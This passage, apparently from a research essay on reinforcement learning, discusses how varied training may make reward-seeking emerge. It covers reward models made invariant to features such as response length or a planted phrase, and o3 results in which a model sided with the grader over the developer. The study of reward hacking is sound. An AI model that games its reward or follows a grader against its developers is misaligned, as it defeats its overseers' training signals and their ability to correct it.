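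*Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and supports this with a more developed toy model. In that model, reward-seeking that starts out rarer needs more varied training to become dominant. Both calculations assume that what a model learns about seeking reward in one environment carries over to the others. More varied training also favours harmless general skills such as arithmetic, not only reward-seeking. The o3 results show a tendency that grew during one run, which is consistent with the hypothesis, but they do not compare varied training with narrow training.

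### Full or partial stability

The case for making a reward model fully invariant to a feature is strongest when the feature is easy to manipulate and adds no information about quality beyond the stable features, as with the planted phrase. A policy under heavy optimisation then resembles an opponent who chooses the shift. The case is weaker for length, which is partly evidence of useful content. Experiments support reducing the influence of length but also show a real risk of overcorrection.

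The more specific claim that the best weight on length depends on how far the policy may move comes from regression theory, not from these experiments. A direct test would vary the weight and the divergence penalty together and have people judge the resulting responses. In the two illustrations above, a weight of 1/4 is best at a divergence of 1 if the policy only pads, but the ordinary weight of 1/2 is best if it can improve quality just as easily. A developer therefore needs to know what the policy is changing as well as how much.

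Developers can often find out by pausing training and asking people to compare the policy's latest responses. This is like collecting a few labels in a new hospital, but quicker when raters can judge a response straight away. The policy changes again as soon as training resumes, though, so the corrected reward model also goes out of date.

Partial stability is harder to justify for learned goals. In a regression, a small weight on an unstable feature causes a small error if the shift is small. But when a policy has to either keep or break a promise, a slight preference for the grader's approval could decide the outcome whenever the grader and the developer disagree. This argument is also theoretical, because the o3 experiments measured how often the model sided with the grader, not how strongly it preferred to.

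Full invariance across training environments does not solve the problem either, because seeking reward is also invariant across them. Developers need evidence from outside the reward, such as the results from the contrastive documents. But if they started rewarding models for passing the test based on those documents, it would become one more grader for a model to satisfy.
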